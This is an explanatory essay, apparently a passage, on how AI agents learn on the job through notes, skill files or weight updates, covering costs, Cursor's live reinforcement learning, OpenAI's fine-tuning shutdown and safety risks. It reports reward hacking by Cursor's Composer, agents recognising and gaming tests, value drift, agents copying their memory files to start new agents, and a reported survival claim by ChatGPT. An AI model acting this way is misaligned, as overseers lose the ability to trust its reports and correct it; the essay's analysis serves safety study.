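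Caching therefore weakens the case for tuning most when the agent is busy, which is also when tuning would otherwise save the most money. Caching helps less if the text keeps changing. If the agent edits a playbook after each task, everything from the first changed line onward has to be cached again, and passages retrieved for one customer's question are rarely useful for the next. Within a single task, though, later calls can usually reuse the text cached by earlier ones.

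### Falling prices and better answers

A company that tunes a model is also betting that the price of context won't drop before it recovers the cost of tuning. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). GPT-6 Luna now costs half that. Cached input is getting cheaper too. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol both cost $2.00 per million tokens of new input, but the cached price fell from $0.20 for GPT-6 Sol to $0.10 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

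Suppose the price of context in the original example falls by 80% after 500,000 calls. The company has recovered $2,500 by then, but it now saves only $0.0002 per call and needs another 12.5 million calls to recover the rest. This assumes the tuned model's extra cost stays the same. If that cost falls too, the company will need fewer calls.

The rule also leaves out the quality of the work, which may matter more than token costs. Suppose each call answers one customer and a wrong answer costs $1 in staff time. If the tuned model gets one more answer in a hundred right, it saves another $0.01 per call, twice the $0.005 saved on context, and the break-even point drops to about 333,000 calls. If it gets one more in a hundred wrong, it never breaks even. So a company should compare the two agents' accuracy before comparing their token costs.

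Sometimes the tuned model is much cheaper to run than the model it replaces, which makes *q* negative. The best-known example is Cursor, a coding tool. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on its highest setting cost $4.14 per task and scored somewhat higher on an index of coding tasks (67 against 63). A saving of $3.70 per task can repay a very large training bill if enough people use the product. Not all of the saving comes from tuning, since Composer 2.5 starts from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

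### Cursor trains on its users' reactions

Most training of coding models takes place in simulated environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but it is harder to simulate the person giving the instructions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor instead trains Composer on live use, a method it had first tried on its code-completion model, Tab. One cycle goes as follows:

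1. The current version of Composer works for users, and the app records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch serious losses of ability.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users.

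A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best on text that the current model wrote. Jackson and colleagues expect that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, and training needs large batches to make progress. Few companies have enough traffic for this, and a payments team with ten releases a week would wait years for one batch.

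Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delay fell by 10.3%. This evidence is more relevant than a benchmark score because it comes from real users doing real work. But Cursor doesn't report starting rates, margins of error, or how many cycles the gains took. A kept edit is also an imperfect sign of quality, because people sometimes keep code they haven't read closely.

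The model also learned to earn reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. At first, Cursor threw out any example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, since it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In a second, less obvious case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. So it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward.

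Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because users who want their work done will notice it. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. That is plausible, but neither case shows users' reactions alone correcting the problem. In the first, Cursor's own filter removed the failures before they could affect the reward. In the second, engineers had to spot the trend on a chart. Users are also unlikely to punish a fault that appears months later, such as a security hole.

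Cursor has since also put more effort into simulated training. For Composer 2.5, released in May, it used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2 and added a form of self-distillation. When the model makes a mistake partway through a task, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the system inserts a short hint at that point and trains the model to act as it would with the hint. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that the company warned that the artificial tasks led to more reward hacking, which it found using monitoring agents.

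SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, for $60 billion according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Cursor (2026) says it now has the computing power to build stronger models that cost less to run, and points to Grok 4.6, which the two companies built together, as an early result. The five-hour cycle may be harder to keep up as agents take on longer jobs. In March, users typically responded within an hour of a suggested edit. If an agent works alone for most of a day, users respond less often, though they judge a finished piece of work each time. Cursor was also looking at versions of Composer for single organisations, which would each have much less data.

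### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI made the opposite choice. It had opened its self-serve fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by the following spring, according to OpenAI, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. At that time, the company listed lower cost and faster responses among the benefits of fine-tuning.

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July, it shut out those that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI will keep running each tuned model until it retires the underlying base model.

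OpenAI gave its reasons in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said it saw fewer uses that need fine-tuning, because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

At OpenAI's prices, a newer model that reads notes can cost less to run than an older fine-tuned model without them. For a call with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 tokens of output, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.0032 without notes. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for GPT-4.1 mini, costs about $0.0025 for the same call even with an additional 20,000 tokens of notes at the full price. A company would still have to test which model does the job better.

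The claim about falling demand is weaker. In the online discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer complains that customers could use supervised fine-tuning only on GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. These models all date from April 2025. A company might well choose a much stronger new model over a tuned old one, and still want to tune the new one if it could. OpenAI also sells the tokens used in prompts, so it isn't a neutral judge of which approach is better.

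The closure shows how losing a base model affects *N*. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the only two models on its current fine-tuning price list, along with every tuned version of them. A customer who trains one on the last permitted day will be able to use it for eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI announced the shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano reached their shutdown date on 23 October, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

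Providers can also end features that store customers' text. OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompts, a feature for saving instructions on its platform, to end on 30 November 2026. Customers could copy those prompts into their own code and use them with another model. They can't copy tuned weights they never had access to, but they can keep the training examples and use them to tune an open model.

Other providers had not followed by May. Sawers notes that customers could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The article also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools. Voss thinks the market has split into a few companies, such as Cursor, that train more than ever on their own products, and everyone else, who improve the harness. That fits the break-even rule, since the first group can spread a large *F* over more traffic.

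### Skill files and memory in mainstream agents

A shared format has helped text methods spread quickly. Anthropic developed skill files for Claude Code and published the format as an open standard in December 2025. *The Agent Skills Open Standard* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft added support within 48 hours. By spring 2026, more than 30 products could read the same files, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor. OpenAI explains that Codex loads a skill's full instructions only when the model selects that skill. This keeps *T* small.

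In August 2026, several companies agreed on a standard for packaging skills. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes the standard, which comes from GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, with Google as a core maintainer. One package can hold a skill, such as instructions for releasing software, and the connection to the tool that carries them out. Before this, developers had to prepare a separate package for each agent. Companies that use Copilot can decide centrally which packages to install or block.

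Even Cursor, which has gone furthest in training on live use, supports readable skill files. Live training improves the model for all users, while a skill file gives the model instructions on how one team works.

Memory has become a standard feature too. In June 2026, OpenAI improved "dreaming", the background process that maintains ChatGPT's memory, and free-tier users benefited most (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). In November, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explained why Claude reviews its notes between sessions. An agent has to decide what to remember before it knows its next task, and a later review lets it reconsider.

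Wide adoption is good evidence that text is convenient, but only indirect evidence that it works well. Many products can easily support a file format. In Liu and colleagues' tests of agent skills, Claude opened all the relevant files in only about half of its runs.

### Companies that sell continual training

While OpenAI was closing its service, several younger companies were raising money to offer something more ambitious. Trajectory, an 18-person company about a year old, raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million and has opened its platform to the public, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Customers connect an open-weight model to their product, collect feedback and retrain the model on it. Harvey and Rogo, which makes AI for finance, already use the platform. MediaPost reports that training is weekly for now, and that the goal is to update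 models every hour or even after every interaction.

Trajectory's feedback may arrive after the model that produced the work has changed, a problem Cursor largely avoids through its speed and traffic. According to AI Engineer, Trajectory is adapting a form of self-distillation to learn from single records with delayed feedback. If that works, smaller companies could train on live use without billions of tokens per cycle.

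Engram, another start-up, trains an adapter for each team on the team's documents and conversations. It works with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram co-founder Dan Biderman says this can cut token use by a factor of 100. He says that for some questions about people and priorities, the trained model uses 100 tokens while the best general models use 100,000. At GPT-6.2 Sol's full input price, using 99,900 fewer tokens would save about $0.20 per call, so training that cost $5,000 would pay for itself after about 25,000 calls.

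This is Biderman's example, not a measured average, and it assumes the general model has to piece the answer together from scattered documents. If many people ask about the same priorities, someone could write a one-page summary, and the general model would no longer need 100,000 tokens either. Biderman himself thinks agents should keep taking notes, and says constantly changing facts are hard to put into weights.

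Established suppliers have also entered the market. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers supervised and reinforcement learning for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Snowflake's *Cortex Training*, which is in public preview, lets companies train open models on logs from their own agents without managing processors. Snowflake says it costs up to 61% less than competing services. Lower prices reduce the computing part of *F*, but customers still have to check their training examples and test the trained model.

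Nearly all of these services need access to the model's weights, which usually means using an open model. Engram could train closed models only in partnership with the companies that own them. AI Engineer reports that when customers prefer a closed model, Trajectory improves the harness around it instead of training the model.

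## Whether competition will push learning into the weights

Most companies that adapt agents today use notes and skill files, mainly because text is cheap and easy to change. Those advantages would matter less if a rival's agent learned the job better through training, and a company that preferred readable notes might have to give them up or lose customers. Some AI safety researchers worry that this could happen across the industry, leaving people unable to read what their agents have learned.

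The argument has four premises:

1. An agent that learns on the job is worth much more than one that doesn't.
2. Learning through text alone falls short on some valuable work.
3. Updating the weights closes that gap at a cost companies can bear.
4. No rule or agreement stops companies from doing it.

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays by Rohan Subramani and colleagues, favours agents that learn only through text but warns that they might be outcompeted. The claim about cost is the weakest of the four, though how weak depends on the kind of weight update.

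### The value of learning at work

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compares a model without memory to a person with severe amnesia. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but nearly every job has details that the instructions leave out. Even a data entry clerk learns which errors keep coming up, and a colleague can help by mentioning two fields that people often swap. Herd expects agents that can learn while in use to have a large economic advantage.

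Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, goes further in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), arguing that the learning has to end up in the weights. A lab can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming task, each in an identical copy of the software, and reinforce whatever worked. This is harder on real websites, since Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that all tried the same checkout. It is impossible for winning a court case or building a company, because nobody can rerun those with one decision changed, and the outcome may take years. A model therefore has to learn such work from the little experience that real use provides. Patel estimates that labs use 30% to 50% of their computing to serve users, and objects that this does almost nothing to improve the models.

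Patel's argument is a better case for the value of learning on the job, which hardly anyone disputes, than for training. By Patel's own account, models in training are about a millionth as efficient as people at learning from data, and a court case that happens once gives them very little to train on. Reading needs far less data, so one corrected note can change what an agent does the next day. Unless training methods improve, text has its biggest advantage on the rare, slow tasks Patel describes. Better methods may come, and Fallah and colleagues got good results by training on single attempts, though only on one narrow task.

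### What notes can't teach

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), a follow-up from August, Patel imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each plays for one session and leaves notes for the next. Patel says that no notes would let the last student play well at the first attempt, however long the line, and that notes will be just as inadequate for many of the skills agents need at work.

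The comparison fits some skills better than others. A beginner lacks the whole skill, whereas a model that joins a software team has already had an enormous amount of programming practice. It needs notes more like those a professional saxophonist might leave a replacement about the hall and the band. In tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, giving an agent text worked much better than training it when it had to learn how a particular environment works. In other studies, training worked better when a model practised hard reasoning for a long time or had to resist a persuasive attacker. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found prompt-based methods insufficient in most of its settings, but those methods let each new task rewrite the lessons from the previous one.

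*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), by a writer who uses the name HunterJay, makes a detailed case for text. After each task, the agent would write a few short notes that always stay in its context window, along with longer documentation that it can look up. Patel objects that a context can't keep growing as an agent learns. HunterJay answers with a rough calculation. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the agent keeps half of it free for the current task. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of new notes per task, the other half lasts for

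500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

A new model may be available by then, which can use the same notes, shorten them and perhaps hold more. HunterJay thinks 1,000 tokens per task is far more than most agents would need. At 100 tokens per task, the space would last 500 days.

By this calculation the notes would fit, but the agent also has to read them on every call. At GPT-6.2 Sol's cached price of $0.10 per million tokens, half a million tokens of notes cost $0.05 per call, or $1.25 for a release that takes 25 calls. Models also tend to use very long inputs less accurately. In practice an agent would move most of its notes into the searchable documentation, where a search can miss them.

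Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought in February 2026 that agents were already learning this way. When Ball started a complex project, Claude Opus 4.6 would look through earlier ones and might mention a data-cleaning step that had caused trouble two months before. Ball saw this as on-the-job learning that needed no breakthrough.

A commenter on HunterJay's essay objects that looking things up is different from acquiring a deep skill. In the commenter's example, a model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but it can't learn to play like the best humans from as much material as those humans study. HunterJay replies that a model could write down its mistakes and play better each time it read the notes. Neither cites a test of how much this would improve its play. Byrnes raises an extreme version of the same objection when he doubts that a model could learn a whole new science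 from context.

Text alone therefore probably falls short on some valuable work, especially skills that take long practice. It is much less clear what share of paid work this is. A newer general model may also close the gap before a company has trained its own, as happened with Harvey's first legal model.

### The price of private weights

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in February 2026 that a company that trains its own lessons into a model has to start again every few months, when a better model comes out, or stay one model behind. He expected it to become clear within the year that skill files and context are good enough for most purposes. Skill files have since spread, which fits the prediction, but investors have also funded companies that sell continual training.

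Private weights also cost more to run. A processor has to read a model's weights from memory for every step of output, which is efficient only if it uses them for many conversations at once. Patel roughly estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to run efficiently. Running a private copy for a single conversation might take over 100 times as much computing for the same output. Adapters avoid much of this cost because customers still share the main model, but an adapter may not hold everything a company wants to teach it.

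A large company might accept the cost. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), Samuel Knoche notes that companies pay more than $200,000 for one senior engineer. If an agent's computing costs $500 a year on shared weights, a hundredfold increase would raise that to $50,000. That could be worth paying for an agent that does an engineer's job, but not for one that answers routine email. A large company may also have enough traffic of its own to keep the processors busy, which would eliminate most of the extra cost.

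Privacy is another obstacle. In a comment on HunterJay's essay, Herd says businesses can't let a developer train on all their internal work. HunterJay replies that notes avoid the problem, since a company's lessons never have to enter a model that others use. A private adapter could offer similar protection, but it would be trained only on that company's experience. Much of the value that Patel sees in deployment data comes from pooling the experience of many users.

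The claim about cost is the weakest because of these obstacles. Training has to work with the data a company is able and willing to use, leave the model's other abilities intact, and pay for itself before the next base model arrives. Cursor seems to meet these conditions because it has heavy traffic and trains one model for all its users, but few other companies have shown that they can meet them.

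### Rules and contracts

Existing rules do little to discourage training models on live use. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observed that the EU's AI Act, the British approach and American executive orders all treat development and deployment as clearly separate. They focus on what happens before deployment, so they cover later changes to a model less thoroughly.

Governments could still decide to restrict such models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that continual learning might not be necessary, and that one way to make AI safe might be to do without it. He was sceptical about international treaties on such matters but didn't rule them out.

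For now, customers' contracts may restrain developers more than the law does, because a business can refuse to let a developer train on its data. Competition could gradually weaken this restraint too. Patel expects labs to offer discounts to customers who agree, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse. Customers might also come to depend on a model that has learned their business, since switching would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one.

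### Shared, private and constantly changing weights

The argument treats three different outcomes as one. In the mildest, a developer periodically retrains a single model that all its customers share. Competition already favours this, because the lab with the best model attracts the most demanding work, and if it can learn from that work, it moves further ahead. If models learned mainly from customers, labs would also want to release them sooner. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. With a delay like that, a lab would lose four months of experience. But each new version is still a fixed model, which the developer can test before release and replace with the previous one if something goes wrong. More frequent retraining leaves less time for testing, and Cursor's whole cycle takes about five hours.

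A developer could instead train a separate model for each customer, as Trajectory and Engram do. This makes the most sense for large companies with unusual work. It also multiplies the testing, because a thousand customers with weekly updates would produce 52,000 versions a year. A fault in one version might affect only one customer and go unnoticed by everyone else.

The most radical outcome is an agent that updates its weights constantly, with no limit on how far it can move from the version people tested. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. This goal covers only the constant updating, because a developer could still limit how far such an agent changes.

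*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in Subramani and colleagues' series, says companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates, especially if readable alternatives can do most office jobs. But it predicts that open-source developers will release such agents once the methods are widespread. If these agents turned out to be much more capable, commercial developers might feel they had to follow.

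The essay also describes a middle course, in which a lab keeps such agents mostly internal, shares them only with highly trusted partners working on complex research, and regularly releases tested snapshots to everyone else. The public would then use fixed models, and the agents that changed most would work largely inside the labs, where outsiders can see least. The essay gives mathematics and cancer research as possible uses, but mathematics is a less convincing example now that models have helped solve long-standing open problems, presumably with fixed weights.

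The argument that competition will push learning into the weights is therefore strong for a shared model that is retrained periodically and plausible for large companies' private models. It is weakest for constant, unlimited updating, which would be the most dangerous of the three.

Text also has the advantage of coming first. According to *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026), another essay in the series, developers will build tools that assume agents' memories are text, find ways for agents to share those memories, and use them to trace bugs. The common format for skill files is an early example. A method based on weights would then have to be enough of an improvement to justify replacing these tools and practices.

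### What a few researchers expect

Subramani and colleagues also surveyed AI safety researchers. Ten responded, and one asked them not to publish the answers. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do by itself the tasks that make up most full-time jobs worldwide or account for more than half of all wages.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will agents that learn continually be widespread within three years? | 5 of 7 put the chance below 50%, including 3 who put it below 30% |
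| Will the first transformative AIs be such agents? | 4 of 6 put the chance above 50%, including 3 who put it above 70% |
| Will continually learning agents based on language models reflect on their goals? | 8 of 9 expect it |
| Will reflection change the goals of early transformative ones significantly? | 3 of 7 expect it |

Subramani and colleagues describe their survey as fairly low-effort, and they changed the essays substantially after running it. Every question was optional, so the totals differ. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. The survey doesn't show whether respondents expected agents to learn through retrieval or through changes to the weights, because its definition of continual learning covered any lasting update during use. Two comments, however, said the definition seemed to require changes to the weights.

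*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* cites an online poll by Herbie Bradley in which most respondents expected the first AI that could take over an office worker's job to learn through text files and retrieval. Respondents to a social media poll aren't a representative sample, though.

Public forecasts differ just as widely. In 2025, Patel's median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does was 2032, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, thought it would take about a decade to fix this weakness and several others. In December 2025, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution in 2026. Whether he was right depends partly on whether better notes count as a satisfying solution.

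### How a test result goes out of date

If learning moves into the weights during use, developers can no longer assume that the model people use is the one they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights from users' reactions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. Later, users object to some of its refusals, and many of these users are security professionals with good reasons for asking. Training favours answers that satisfy users, so CodeBot slowly becomes less likely to refuse. After six months the original test report is wrong, even though nobody has attacked the system. CodeBot may also have learned how to exploit security holes from experts who discussed them for legitimate reasons.

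Regular retesting would catch some of this. But if the agent also learns from the tests, it may learn to recognise them and behave more cautiously while being tested.

Developers would also have less control over what a model knows. They can leave dangerous material out of the original training data, but an agent that learns in use may acquire it later. Filtering new data would help, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could supply the material one piece at a time. This is harder to detect than an attack through current fine-tuning services, which can check a whole dataset at once. If the agent stores its lessons as text, a filter can also check the stored text.

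Text memory makes tests less informative too, though less so. Testers can fill an agent's store with invented notes, but they can't easily recreate months of events that led to one another. The essay expresses cautious optimism that tests will still be good enough for agents whose updates are text-based and limited. If they aren't, the owner can at least empty the store and return to the tested model.

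### How an agent's values might shift

Learning can unintentionally change an agent's values, meaning whatever makes it prefer some outcomes to others. One cause is rewarding the agent for doing its job. The essay compares this with people becoming less honest about their time when their pay depends on billable hours. An agent trained to increase sales figures might similarly learn to manipulate customers. A lab can remove such incentives from its own training tasks, but it has much less control over the work its customers give an agent.

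An agent's values can also change in practice when one of its concepts changes. Herd gives the example of an agent whose core values are to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If it comes to believe that some animals or AI systems are people, it will apply the same values very differently. Knoche makes the related point that refusals may stop working once a model learns to classify the same request in another way.

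An agent might also revise its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term value systematization for when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral views and becomes a utilitarian. An agent might start doing this when helpfulness and honesty conflict and it has to decide which matters more. The result could be an improvement, such as greater concern for animals, or it could be monstrous. If the agent has memory, it can build on its conclusion the next day instead of losing it when the session ends.

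There is little direct evidence for any of this. Herd mentions reports of ChatGPT claiming that it is self-aware and wants to survive, possibly because of its memory feature, but hasn't tried to reproduce them. Herd suggests giving existing agents a memory and observing how their stated beliefs and values develop in simulated settings. The agents wouldn't need to be very capable for this.

Herd's argument applies to notes as well as weights, but if an agent writes "AI systems are people" in its memory, someone can find the sentence and delete it. A similar change in the weights might show only in the agent's behaviour, and perhaps only in situations that nobody tests.

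### Where readable text fails as a safeguard

People can read an agent's notes only if there aren't too many. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens of notes a day produces about 6,000 words, by HunterJay's estimate. A company with 100 such agents would produce 600,000 words a day, which would take one person 40 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Other models would have to do most of the reading, and they can miss things.

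Competition could also make agents' notes harder for people to read as agents get better at using them, even if the lessons stay in text. HunterJay suggests training models to write useful notes. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, and a second copy would use them to do another task. The reward would depend on how well both copies did, minus a penalty for long notes. HunterJay acknowledges that this might push models towards very dense notes that people struggle to understand.

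A clear note can still mislead readers about why an agent behaves as it does. The experiments with altered memories showed that agents often overlook their condensed lessons. An agent with a note about approvals might ask for approval for some other reason, such as the wording of the request.

Harmful lessons are also easier to copy as text. A large model's weights take up a lot of space and companies guard them, but a few small files may contain everything an agent has learned in use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a scenario in which agents copy the files that define their personality and start new agents with them. It also summarises an argument by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread because it gives an agent a motive to pass it on. In a more ordinary case,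 an agent records a bad shortcut in a shared file, and the whole team's agents start using it. Still, the essay expresses more concern about shared memories that nobody can read.

### Limiting, retesting and reading updates

One response is to limit how far an agent can move from its tested version. A limit on each update isn't enough, because small changes add up. For a set of test situations, let *d*(*A*, *B*) be the largest difference between the probabilities that versions *A* and *B* give to any behaviour. If no single update changes the agent by more than ε, then after *n* updates all we know is that

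*d*(*M*₀, *M*ₙ) ≤ *n*ε

where *M*₀ is the tested version and *M*ₙ the current one. With daily updates of at most 0.2 percentage points, the probability of a harmful action could rise by as much as 36 points in 180 days. To prevent this, the developer has to measure *d*(*M*₀, *M*ₙ) itself and stop or retest the agent when it reaches a set limit.

A single tight limit on how much an agent's behaviour can change would also block useful learning. For example, an agent that used to release software right away and now has to wait for approval must change its behaviour almost completely in that situation. The developer could set a strict limit for refusals and a looser one for office procedures, but would still have to think of the right test situations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes such limits, along with automatic retesting, detailed logs of what a model has learned, and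 a separation between the parts that learn and the parts responsible for safe behaviour. It acknowledges that none of these is fully developed.

A recent experiment used a simpler method to keep changes from accumulating, which was to start every session from the original weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how researchers at six American universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them to get better at mathematics. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers also want a person to approve each edited model. A company that reset its model every session and waited for approval would improve it more slowly, and a rival that let the gains accumulate might overtake it. Such limits would therefore last longer if they applied to all competitors.

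Patel thinks governments should avoid fixing detailed safety rules before anyone knows how these systems will work. If governments want to test models, Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead of one test before release. A model updated daily would go through about 90 versions between quarterly inspections. Also requiring a new test after a certain amount of change would catch a sudden shift earlier, if the change were measured well.

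Another approach is to test how an agent develops. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes a proposal by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues to put agents through long series of sessions in a controlled setting, then train a second model on the records to predict how particular experiences will change an agent's behaviour. They warn that tiny differences in experience might lead to very different behaviour. If so, even many good results in the test setting would not guarantee one elsewhere.

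The same essay recommends designing memory so that people can inspect it. Ideally, the agent stores memories in ordinary language and mentions the ones it uses in its reasoning, and people can see how it finds them and can detach them from the model. Where text alone isn't good enough, the essay suggests making the most safety-critical changes through prompts and the rest through training. The two kinds of change may be hard to separate, since a lesson about when to ask for approval affects both safety and speed.

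Weights may also become easier to read. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports that GPT-6 Astra examined the weights of a small model and worked out that it had been trained to play the video game Pong. Astra also edited the weights of a small language model to fix a known fault, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test about sixfold. AI researcher Fazl Barez of Oxford University thinks Astra could do this only because its training included similar experiments by people. Both models were also thousands of times smaller than Astra, and reading what a large agent has learned from months of work would be much harder.
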